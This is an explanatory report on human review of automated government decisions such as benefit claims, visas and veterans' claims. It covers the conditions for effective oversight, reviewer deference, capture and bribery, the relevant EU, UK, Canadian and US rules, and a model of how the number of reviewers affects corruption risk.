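# Human review of automated government decisions: the risks of relying on a few reviewers

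## What human review of an automated government decision is

In human review of an automated government decision, an official checks a decision that software has made or largely determined about a person or firm. Governments use such software to score benefit claims, sort visa applications and pick out cases for fraud checks. The software may follow fixed rules, such as an income limit, or it may be a trained model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from past cases. The official, called the reviewer, checks the software's output either before it takes effect or on appeal. A reviewer's departure from the software's recommendation is called an override.

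Human reviewers are useful because software, though fast and cheap, can lack context and fail to recognise an unusual case. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) traces the demand for human involvement to the serious harm that can follow when software errs. A reviewer might catch the error, but whether they do depends on much more than their presence.

### One claim, from intake to appeal

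Take an invented case. Ruth Dallow, a cleaner whose hours have fallen, applies to a housing support scheme. Her claim passes through six stages.

1. Intake. Dallow fills in an online form, gives her monthly income as £640 and uploads her payslips. The software fetches her earnings from the tax office, where last month's figure is £910, because her employer paid some overdue holiday money. A clerk could ring her about the mismatch at this point, if the agency employs one to do so.
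2. Score. A model puts the probability that the claim is false at 0.81. Nobody touches the individual claim here. The people with influence over this stage acted months earlier, when they chose the data and the past cases from which the model would learn.
3. Recommendation. Managers have set a threshold of 0.70. Claims that score lower go straight to payment. Dallow's scores higher, so the software recommends refusal and sends it to a reviewer. Whoever sets the threshold also settles how many claims a person will ever see.
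4. The reviewer's screen. The reviewer sees the score, the words "income mismatch" and the recommendation. The payslips, which explain the whole thing, sit in a second tab. The reviewer can accept, override or ask Dallow for more documents. Accepting takes one click and overriding takes a written reason.
5. The decision letter. If the reviewer accepts, a refusal goes out. An official wrote the template and the reviewer can add to it, so a person can still make sure that Dallow learns about the £910 and about her right to appeal.
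6. Appeal. If she appeals, another official or a tribunal looks at the claim again and can reverse the refusal.

Details that look clerical, such as the written reason for an override or the letter to the claimant, can decide the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they doubt they could explain themselves well. The British charity Child Poverty Action Group studied Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and its report *You reap what you code* (2023) lists inadequate reasons and inaccurate statements of appeal rights among the failures it found. A claimant who does not know she can appeal never reaches the sixth stage, the last human check on her case.

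A similar real system operates at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays advances to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. In 2024/25 it paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. According to the department's public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The claimant can appeal in the usual way. Unlike in Dallow's case, the employee does not see the risk rating or learn that a model generated the referral. The department also mixes in randomly chosen control cases, so a referral alone is weaker evidence of fraud. These precautions are meant to reduce automation bias, a tendency measured in many experiments to accept a system's output without enough checking,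 even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Where the person stands in the process

Agencies can put the reviewer in quite different places, and the phrase "human review" covers most of them.

Under full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at the case first. South Africa used an automated vetting system to identify who was eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020. The High Court later found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* advises Australian agencies to assume that software can never fully take over a decision that the law leaves to an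 official's discretion.

Decision support is software that gives a score or recommendation to an official who formally decides. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing on human oversight, that the process is in effect automated if the official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says agencies should treat the system as if it ran on its own and design the oversight accordingly.

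Review on appeal happens after the decision has taken effect, and only for people who ask for it. It can correct Dallow's refusal, but she may have missed a month's rent by then.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each decision, or can stop it, before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person who must approve as a gate, because the process produces nothing without them, and the person who can stop it as a switch, because the process runs by default. They use "in the loop" only for the gate and "on the loop" for the switch. Other writers define the terms differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person on the loop handles exceptions, while a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance.

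A gate, where a person must approve every case, is not necessarily the stronger protection. That person may be rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without really examining them, whatever the reason. Baum and Laux conclude that a reviewer who does this provides no oversight, even though decisions cannot go ahead without their approval, and that a well-prepared official who can intervene when needed may protect people better. Data-protection law has its own tests for when a person's involvement counts.

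Few agencies with millions of cases can review every decision before it takes effect, so they review some. One method is to review the cases that the system flags, which is what happens to Dallow. Another is to draw a sample, preferably at random, and check it for errors. The EDPS accepts sampling as practical for high volumes but notes that it usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. Baum and Laux judge a review by its timing. By their test, a weekly batch review can still stop a bad decision if the agency holds the letters until the review is over, but a review the day after the letters go out can only improve later decisions.

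The British advances model shows what flagged-only review leaves out. The department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes as its ultimate safeguard that there is "always a human intervention and decision". Two paragraphs later it compares the payment times of flagged requests with those of requests "approved automatically". The two statements fit together only if the promise covers the flagged requests. That is a reasonable thing to promise, since it means the model cannot refuse anyone without a person agreeing. But it also means that reviewers have no say over who gets flagged. In 2024/25 the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while reviewers turned down the referred requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. The department took this as a sign that the model needed retraining. No individual reviewer could have seen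 it from the cases on their own screen. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, puts the general point briefly: oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. (Its experiment covered the routing of outputs and did not test reviewers.)

### Four conditions for effective oversight

If Dallow's claim does reach a reviewer, that person must meet four conditions for the review to do any good, according to Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. They derived the conditions from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. The EDPS adopted the conditions with some changes of wording.

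The reviewer needs the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power and exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator whose algorithm standardised British school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The reviewer also needs access to enough information (epistemic access) about the case, the system and the possible interventions to tell when something is wrong and what would fix it. The reviewer doesn't need perfect knowledge. The payslips and the reason for the high score would be enough for Dallow's reviewer.

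The two texts differ on the third condition. Sterz and colleagues require self-control, meaning that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Their examples of people lacking self-control mostly involve states of mind and body, such as severe lack of sleep or drifting attention in a dull job. The EDPS requires agency and is mainly concerned with the workplace. An official has agency if they can override the system when appropriate without fearing how their employer will respond. Poland's employment service ran a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories. Client advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, which left those advisers with little agency in the EDPS's sense.

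Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions. For Sterz and colleagues, this means intending to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of everyone affected. They say a reviewer can fall short through low motivation, conflicting interests or ill intent. Their example of ill intent is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

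Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. They summarize it as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Power, knowledge and self-control together make a person responsible for what happens, but a reviewer can have all three and still be ineffective, as the racist admissions officer is. Better tools, more information and wider authority therefore help a well-meaning reviewer do better work, but they also let a badly motivated one do more damage.

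Most of the debate about human oversight concerns power, information and agency. Wagner and colleagues' questions about reviewers' working conditions cover the options reviewers have, the data they see, the time they get, and the accountability and liability they carry. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), sets out five preconditions for successful monitoring and intervention. These are the availability, detection and interpretation of information, the feasibility of intervention, and the reviewer's capability. The framework includes motive as "willingness", one item within capability, and as "intentions" in the template that organisations fill in. Sterz and colleagues found "little direct equivalent" in the EU's AI Act to their condition that reviewers have fitting intentions, since the Act deals with actions, although they thought its penalties would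 encourage compliance.

The imbalance is understandable, because an engineer can redesign a screen and a manager can allow more time per case, but neither can make a reviewer act in good faith. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions, and expresses hope that satisfying work will make good intentions more likely. The EDPS likewise recommends clear roles, ethical training and a culture of accountability. These measures can help a reviewer who is tired or under pressure, but they are much less useful against one who takes bribes.

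The EDPS describes some measures that depend less on any one reviewer's goodwill. Under the four-eyes principle, two people must agree before a decision takes effect. They can work one after the other, or separately without knowing each other's answer. In an external audit, a body outside the agency examines the system and the people who review it. The EDPS also discusses "institutionalised distrust", the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or self-interested.

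### Deference, capture and compromise

Three of the many ways human review can fail concern what the reviewer does with the power to decide. Dallow's claim can show how they differ.

In deference, the reviewer clicks "accept" when the system recommends refusal, without opening the payslips in the second tab. The cause may be automation bias, forty other claims in the queue, or a manager who discourages overrides. The reviewer means Dallow no harm and would probably be upset to learn about the holiday money. Deference mostly reflects a lack of information or agency, but Sterz and colleagues observe that long experience of a reliable system can make reviewers careless, which might also count as a failure of intention.

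Capture is a lasting shift in which reviewers come to serve the agency's targets, a supplier or an outside party instead of the public purpose of the review. For example, a captured reviewer reads and understands the payslips but still refuses the claim, because the office counts refusals towards a savings target and everyone on the team has learned to find reasons to refuse. Capture can happen without any payment, and the reviewer may sincerely believe that this is the job.

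A conflict of interest, which people often confuse with capture, is a private interest or tie that could influence an official's judgement, whether or not it does. If the reviewer's brother works for the firm that sold the agency its model, the reviewer has a conflict of interest even if they handle every claim properly.

Compromise is the loss of a particular reviewer's integrity through bribery, coercion or misuse of the reviewer's account. Suppose Dallow had applied through a broker who filed claims for a fee and paid the reviewer to release any flagged claim with the broker's reference on it. The reviewer would have overridden the recommendation, and Dallow would have received her support. That decision would have been correct, because she was entitled to the support, but the reviewer would also have released the claim if Dallow, her job and her payslips had been made up.

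Bribery is the clearest example of an attack on fitting intentions. The other forms of compromise fit the scheme less neatly. A reviewer under threat may still want to do the job properly but not be free to, which Sterz and colleagues would count as a loss of self-control. When someone else logs in with the reviewer's password, the reviewer's intentions have no bearing on the case, however good they are.

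The errors also differ. A deferring reviewer passes on the system's mistakes in either direction. A captured reviewer adds a bias, towards refusal in Dallow's office, and colleagues working to the same target are likely to share it. A bribed reviewer may decide nearly every case well and wrongly decide only the ones somebody has paid for. Yet the agency's log could show "recommendation accepted", with a name and a time, both for the reviewer who never opened the payslips and for the one who read them and refused anyway.

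## What the law requires of reviewers and what it leaves open

Most laws on human review require that a person take part in the decision, but few say anything about who that person should be. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, read 41 documents from around the world that set rules or give guidance on how people should oversee government algorithms. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child protection. Green sorted them by the phrase on which each one relies:

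- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes "solely" by itself. All are laws or bills, and many follow the model of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Twelve of them also let people ask for a human to look at an automated decision afterwards.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. Ten of these concern the American risk-scoring tools, whose developers and users point out that officials are free to ignore the score.
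- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, because their authors saw that a person's involvement can be superficial.

None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three recurring elements in them: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

### Green's case against these rules

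Green argues that none of these approaches provides the protection it is meant to. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is easy to escape because nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of the law. In courts and child protection, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the rule changes nothing there. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the studies Green reviews found that people follow bad advice and reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. Requiring "meaningful" human input adds little protection, because most officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree with the software, explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

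Green also argues that the rules do harm by making a doubtful algorithm look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, provided the judges kept their discretion. The court knew of the doubts about the tool and ordered that a list of them accompany the scores. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and in that case somebody has to establish that it is good enough to do so, which can't be done by leaving the matter to the judge's discretion.

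The rules also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it. The chief put the failure down to "a horrible investigation", though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a bad mistake, but their superiors had chosen to give them the system.

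Green would not abolish human review. The proposed remedy is to make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, in two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. The report must also contain evidence that the planned human review works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with lay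 people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring after launch to check, for instance, whether overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do with new regulations.

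For Ruth Dallow's housing claim, this would require the agency to show before launch that reviewers who see the words "income mismatch" can tell a late holiday payment from fraud. Green found no policy that required such a test.

### Objections to the proposal

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion. Green cites an evaluation of the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, agree with Green and accuse writers and vendors of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems look safer than they are. But the review of over a hundred studies they rely on found mixed results. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not.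 Human review may therefore be worth having in some offices and not in others, which is a reason to test it, as Green proposes, but also not to presume that it fails.

But testing requires someone to know the right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that many of the decisions people oversee may have no agreed answer. An investigator can establish what Dallow earned, but only another legal procedure can check whether a criminal sentence was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experiments on each oversight arrangement might be the gold standard, but expect legislators to be reluctant to pay for them.

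There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. The Dutch data protection authority, discussed below, argues that human discretion may protect the dignity of the person concerned. This is a fair argument against judging review by its error rate alone, but discretion does little for a claimant whose reviewer doesn't examine the case.

Green's tests are also limited as a safeguard against capture and bribery, because they would measure whether reviewers acting in good faith improve decisions. An official could pass every test and start taking bribes two years after the system launches.

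### What the main rules say

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The article does not describe the official who intervenes. Guidelines from European regulators partly do so, requiring the oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

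The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the court ruled that a decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability counts as automated even if a person takes the final step. If Dallow's reviewer refuses nearly everyone who scores above 0.70, those refusals are arguably automated decisions.

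The European Commission has tried to loosen this rule. Its proposal would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft compromise between member states dropped the change.

The Dutch regulator has done the most detailed work on what makes intervention meaningful. The consultation draft of its guide, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers the reviewer's competence, workload and authority, and whether reviewers suffer for overriding the algorithm. In the draft, the regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but warns against daily targets. It also suggests a "team-in-the-loop" where one person can't master both the subject and the software. The draft covers one kind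 of pressure on a reviewer's intentions, with the example of an insurance claims intermediary that tells reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. It does not discuss a reviewer's own outside interests. The final guide, published in July 2025, covers people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

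The regulator applied this idea to tax in advice from October 2024, summarised in a parliamentary answer in the Tweede Kamer (2025). It accepted that agencies may use software to pick out risky cases without a specific law, but only to help decide whether to make enquiries. The person may face consequences only after meaningful human intervention. Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, later listed the regulator's concerns about its practice. One was that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate that it did. An agency can apparently run human review for years without being able to show that it was meaningful.

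Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. The Act also relaxes the underlying rule by letting organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, hear objections and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

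The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for human review. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". These duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU legislators agreed on a new timetable in May 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, employment and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

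Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and sorts their systems into four levels of impact. A person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, while the software can decide alone at the two lowest. Departments must train the staff who oversee the system and, for higher-impact systems, obtain a peer review, which examines the software but not the person who makes the decision.

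In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, including testing before launch, impact assessments, adequate training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

The table shows what each text requires of the individual reviewer.

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time | Minimum number of reviewers | Independence from the supplier | Disclosure of interests |
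|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidelines only | In guidelines only | No | No | No | No |
| Dutch guide to Article 22 (March 2025 draft, not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes, no fixed amount | No, a team is optional | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not named, though "support" might include it | Two, for remote biometric identification only | No | No |
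| Canada's Directive | Yes, through training | Yes, at the two highest levels | No | No | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, through training | In general terms | No | No | No | No |

The last three columns are almost empty. General ethics rules may oblige an official to declare a financial interest, but none of these texts makes such a declaration a condition of reviewing a system's output. A reviewer whose brother works for the firm that sold the model could still satisfy Article 26(2) by being trained, authorised and well supported. An office where one person reviews every flagged claim could also comply. The law deals much more with the risk that reviewers do too little than with the risk that they serve someone else's interests.

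### The two-person rule and its exemptions

Article 14(5) of the AI Act is the exception in that it sets a minimum number of reviewers. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

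The two-person requirement has a wide exemption. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments have most use for remote identification in these fields, so national parliaments will largely decide how widely the rule applies.

Even where the rule applies, the two people can be less independent than one might expect. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, allow both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recitals, an automatic record of the two checks in the system's log could be enough. Requiring a second signature makes bribery more expensive if the briber has to find and pay another person, but it may not add much expense if the two officers share a desk and a supervisor.

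### Automation bias as a legal duty

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but they doubt that it will work as written.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the duty falls on the supplier alone. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls the reviewer's workload, training, working environment and accountability for mistakes, all of which psychological research links to automation bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that the agency must also act on the causes it controls, but they present this as a plausible reading, not as settled law.

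The word "aware" is also unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. They also see a risk that a supplier, to be safe, could design the system so that reviewers reject its output too readily, and that the people affected would bear some of the harm.

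Enforcement looks hardest of all, because one bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased. Psychologists normally need many observations and a controlled experiment to show that. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the warnings that reviewers received or check time stamps for signs of inattention. The experts would also need a standard for what the reviewer should have decided. Suppose a supplier promises that its hiring software selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, but it picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%. A reviewer who lets the result stand might be deferring to the software, or might have soundly judged that a difference of one person does not prove unfairness. EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the supplier's figure.

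Some systems may escape these duties. Article 6(3) of the Act lets suppliers assess for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. One ground covers systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on software that is only supposed to support them, and that the Act sets no standard for checking whether the human role was real. This exemption is narrower for benefit claims than their account suggests, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals. They also argue that, after the SCHUFA ruling, an agency could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

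### The dispute over Homeland Security's classifications

American agencies can similarly avoid the safeguards for high-impact AI by deciding that a particular use doesn't qualify, and critics say that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does this often. Memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses qualify, including many in law enforcement, but agencies can override that presumption for a particular use.

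In the list of AI uses it published in January 2026, the department classified 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that the department justified most of the 46 determinations by saying that the technology only supported a decision. One of them is for ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts addresses from records for officers looking for people to deport.

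Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole in the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. As long as a human technically makes the final decision, an agency can say that the output was never the principal basis for it. Froude replies that people cannot disregard an output once they have seen it, and that the software has already chosen what to show them. One example is a network of surveillance towers on the border that detect movement and alert agents when the moving object is probably a person. The department says that the AI "merely alerts". But Froude argues that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

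The towers are a good example, because no agent will ever review what the software ignores. Froude's broader claim, that nobody can judge an output independently after seeing it, is harder to use as a legal test because it would make almost any tool high-impact. The wording provides a better argument. Just Security notes that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one, and that the department already read the phrase narrowly under the Biden administration's earlier memo. On the ordinary reading, an address that sends officers to a particular door seems to qualify.

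The US Department of Homeland Security did not answer FedScoop's requests for comment in January or July. The closest it has come to a reply is the justification in its own inventory, where it says that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and that officers "review and validate" them before determining actions. It gives no figures on how often officers reject a lead or how long they spend on one. The department does classify Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for immigration agents, as high-impact, although in January the immigration enforcement agency was using it without a finished impact assessment or an appeal process.

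A July update to the inventory moved some tools out of the high-impact category. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and erased its earlier risk-management entries. The department did give a reason for a visa database with facial recognition, again that the output was not a principal basis for any decision. The department's own chief AI officer makes each determination, according to the DHS AI Explorer, a website that republishes the inventory. Green's proposal would also start with the agency's written justification, but a public body could then reject it.

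## Why a small number of reviewers is a risk

The law mostly allows agencies to rely on one or two reviewers. An agency can end up doing so without ever deciding to, if its caseload grows without an increase in the number of people who can judge the cases.

### How agencies end up with few reviewers

Agencies buy automation partly to save staff time, so they have little reason to hire more reviewers when the software lets them process more cases. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits to veterans, uses software to gather and summarise the evidence in a claim for an official called a rater, who decides the claim. According to The War Horse, a news site about the American military, the VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024. In 2025 it stopped hiring and raised compulsory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. By May 2026 it had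 cut the number of claims pending for more than 125 days by over 70%.

The raters also have to catch the software's mistakes. VA employees say that the tool makes errors that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). Officials say that AI will not replace the people who process claims, but Democrats in Congress worry about staffing levels (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Some claims already have no reviewer. The department's inspector general, VA OIG, found that automation processed them from beginning to end, and that the VA checked the quality of automated claims less rigorously than that of traditional ones.

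Faster decisions can also move work to the smaller group of people who handle appeals. A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a "higher-level review" before going to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of these reviews pending has doubled since President Trump took office in January 2025. A senior VA official told Congress that veterans still appeal around 11% of decisions, so the growth in appeals may reflect the growth in decisions. Even so, more appeals mean more files to read. The board now expects its top lawyers to draft four decisions a week instead of three, citing their experience. In a 40-hour week, this cuts the time for each decision from 13 hours and 20 minutes to ten hours. Some files contain a thousand pieces of evidence, so a lawyer who spent all ten hours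 reading would have 36 seconds for each piece.

Hiring more people does not solve the problem quickly, because expertise takes time to build. The VA's accuracy rate for individual medical issues was close to 97% until spring 2022, fell to 90% by the end of the Biden administration, and had recovered to about 94% by May 2026. Some observers told The War Horse that the thousands of new employees needed time to train. Overtime and pressure for speed may also have contributed to the drop. But a manager who has just seen new staff make mistakes has good reason to send difficult cases to the few people who already know how to decide them.

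Other agencies deliberately send the exceptions to one office. The EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, will screen visitors from countries whose citizens need no visa. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes how software will compare applications with watchlists and risk indicators. When an application matches a record in an EU database, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check it and, if needed, forward it to a national unit for the final decision.

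The central unit has over 200 staff, according to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit*, but they include people who help travellers with the form, manage data and write the screening rules. The unit will also operate around the clock, and if each employee works 1,600 hours a year, it takes between five and six people to keep one desk staffed. Even if all 200 checked applications, only about 36 would be at work at any moment. With a million flagged applications a year, they would have at most 19 minutes for each. Screening has not started yet. The EU has removed the launch dates from its website, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, expects no rollout before 2027.

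Britain has shown that a government can pay for many reviewers when it expects them to save money. Its Targeted Case Review programme looks for errors in existing Universal Credit claims, though it wasn't set up to check a model's output. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025, including a contractor's staff. Reviewers completed 923,630 reviews in 2024/25, found something wrong in 20% of them, and saved an estimated £901 million. If all 5,930 had worked the whole year, each would have completed about 156 reviews, spending roughly ten hours on each one. The true time was probably shorter, since the programme was still growing during the year.

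If the software in Ruth Dallow's invented housing office flags 24,000 claims a year and three people review them, each reviewer gets 8,000 claims, or 40 on each of 200 working days. That leaves 12 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day without breaks.

### What the number of reviewers changes

Having few reviewers affects corruption as well as the time spent on each case. A simple model can isolate the effect on corruption. Its figures are illustrative and are not estimates of how often officials take bribes.

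Suppose that each reviewer has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that an office with R reviewers has at least one corrupt reviewer is then 1 − 0.99^R, which is 3.0% for three reviewers and 63% for 100. But a corrupt reviewer handles a third of the claims in the office of three and only 1% in the office of 100. If the agency assigns claims at random, the expected share that goes to corrupt reviewers is 1% in both offices.

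The two offices differ in how the harm is distributed. The office of three has a 97% chance of having no corrupt reviewers and a 3% chance of having corrupt reviewers handle at least 8,000 claims a year. The office of 100 probably has at least one corrupt reviewer, but the chance that it has five or more is only about 0.3%. Which office is preferable depends on the kind of harm. If the agency only loses money on false claims, the average loss is the same, though most managers would presumably prefer a steady small loss to a small chance of losing control of a third of their cases. At a border, a single wrongly admitted person might do all the damage, in which case having fewer reviewers is safer.

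Assuming that reviewers are independent favors the larger office. Reviewers who share a manager, or who learned the job from one another, may also learn how to sell decisions. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that everyone in an office is corrupt, and otherwise nobody is, so the number of reviewers doesn't affect the risk.

Random assignment matters even more. Suppose 1,200 of the 24,000 applicants (5%) would pay for an approval. If one signature is enough, and these applicants can identify a corrupt reviewer and get their claims to that person, one reviewer can approve all their claims.

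| | 3 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one reviewer is corrupt | 3.0% | 63% |
| Share of all claims that one corrupt reviewer handles under random assignment | 33% | 1% |
| Expected bought approvals a year under random assignment | 12 | 12 |
| Expected bought approvals a year if paying applicants can reach a corrupt reviewer | 36 | 761 |

In this case, adding reviewers makes matters much worse, because it gives applicants more people to try. The figure of 761 is too high in practice. A reviewer in the larger office would normally decide 240 claims a year, and colleagues might notice one who decided 1,200. But even if corrupt reviewers never exceeded their normal load, the expected number would be about 240, compared with 36 in the small office. Applicants can easily reach a particular reviewer, for example by applying at a certain branch or hiring a broker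 who knows whose shift it is. Random assignment and second signatures are the usual remedies, but they also have weaknesses.

### How much a reviewer has to sell

The model so far treats honesty as a fixed trait. Suppose instead that reviewers are purely self-interested and take bribes whenever it pays. Let N be the number of cases in a year for which someone would pay, R the number of reviewers and b the bribe per case. Random assignment gives each reviewer N/R paying cases, worth bN/R in total. Let p be the probability that the agency discovers the whole scheme, in which case the reviewer forfeits the bribes and suffers a loss L, which includes salary, pension and any punishment. The reviewer's expected gain is (1 − p)bN/R and the expected loss is pL, so the reviewer accepts if:

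(1 − p)bN/R > pL

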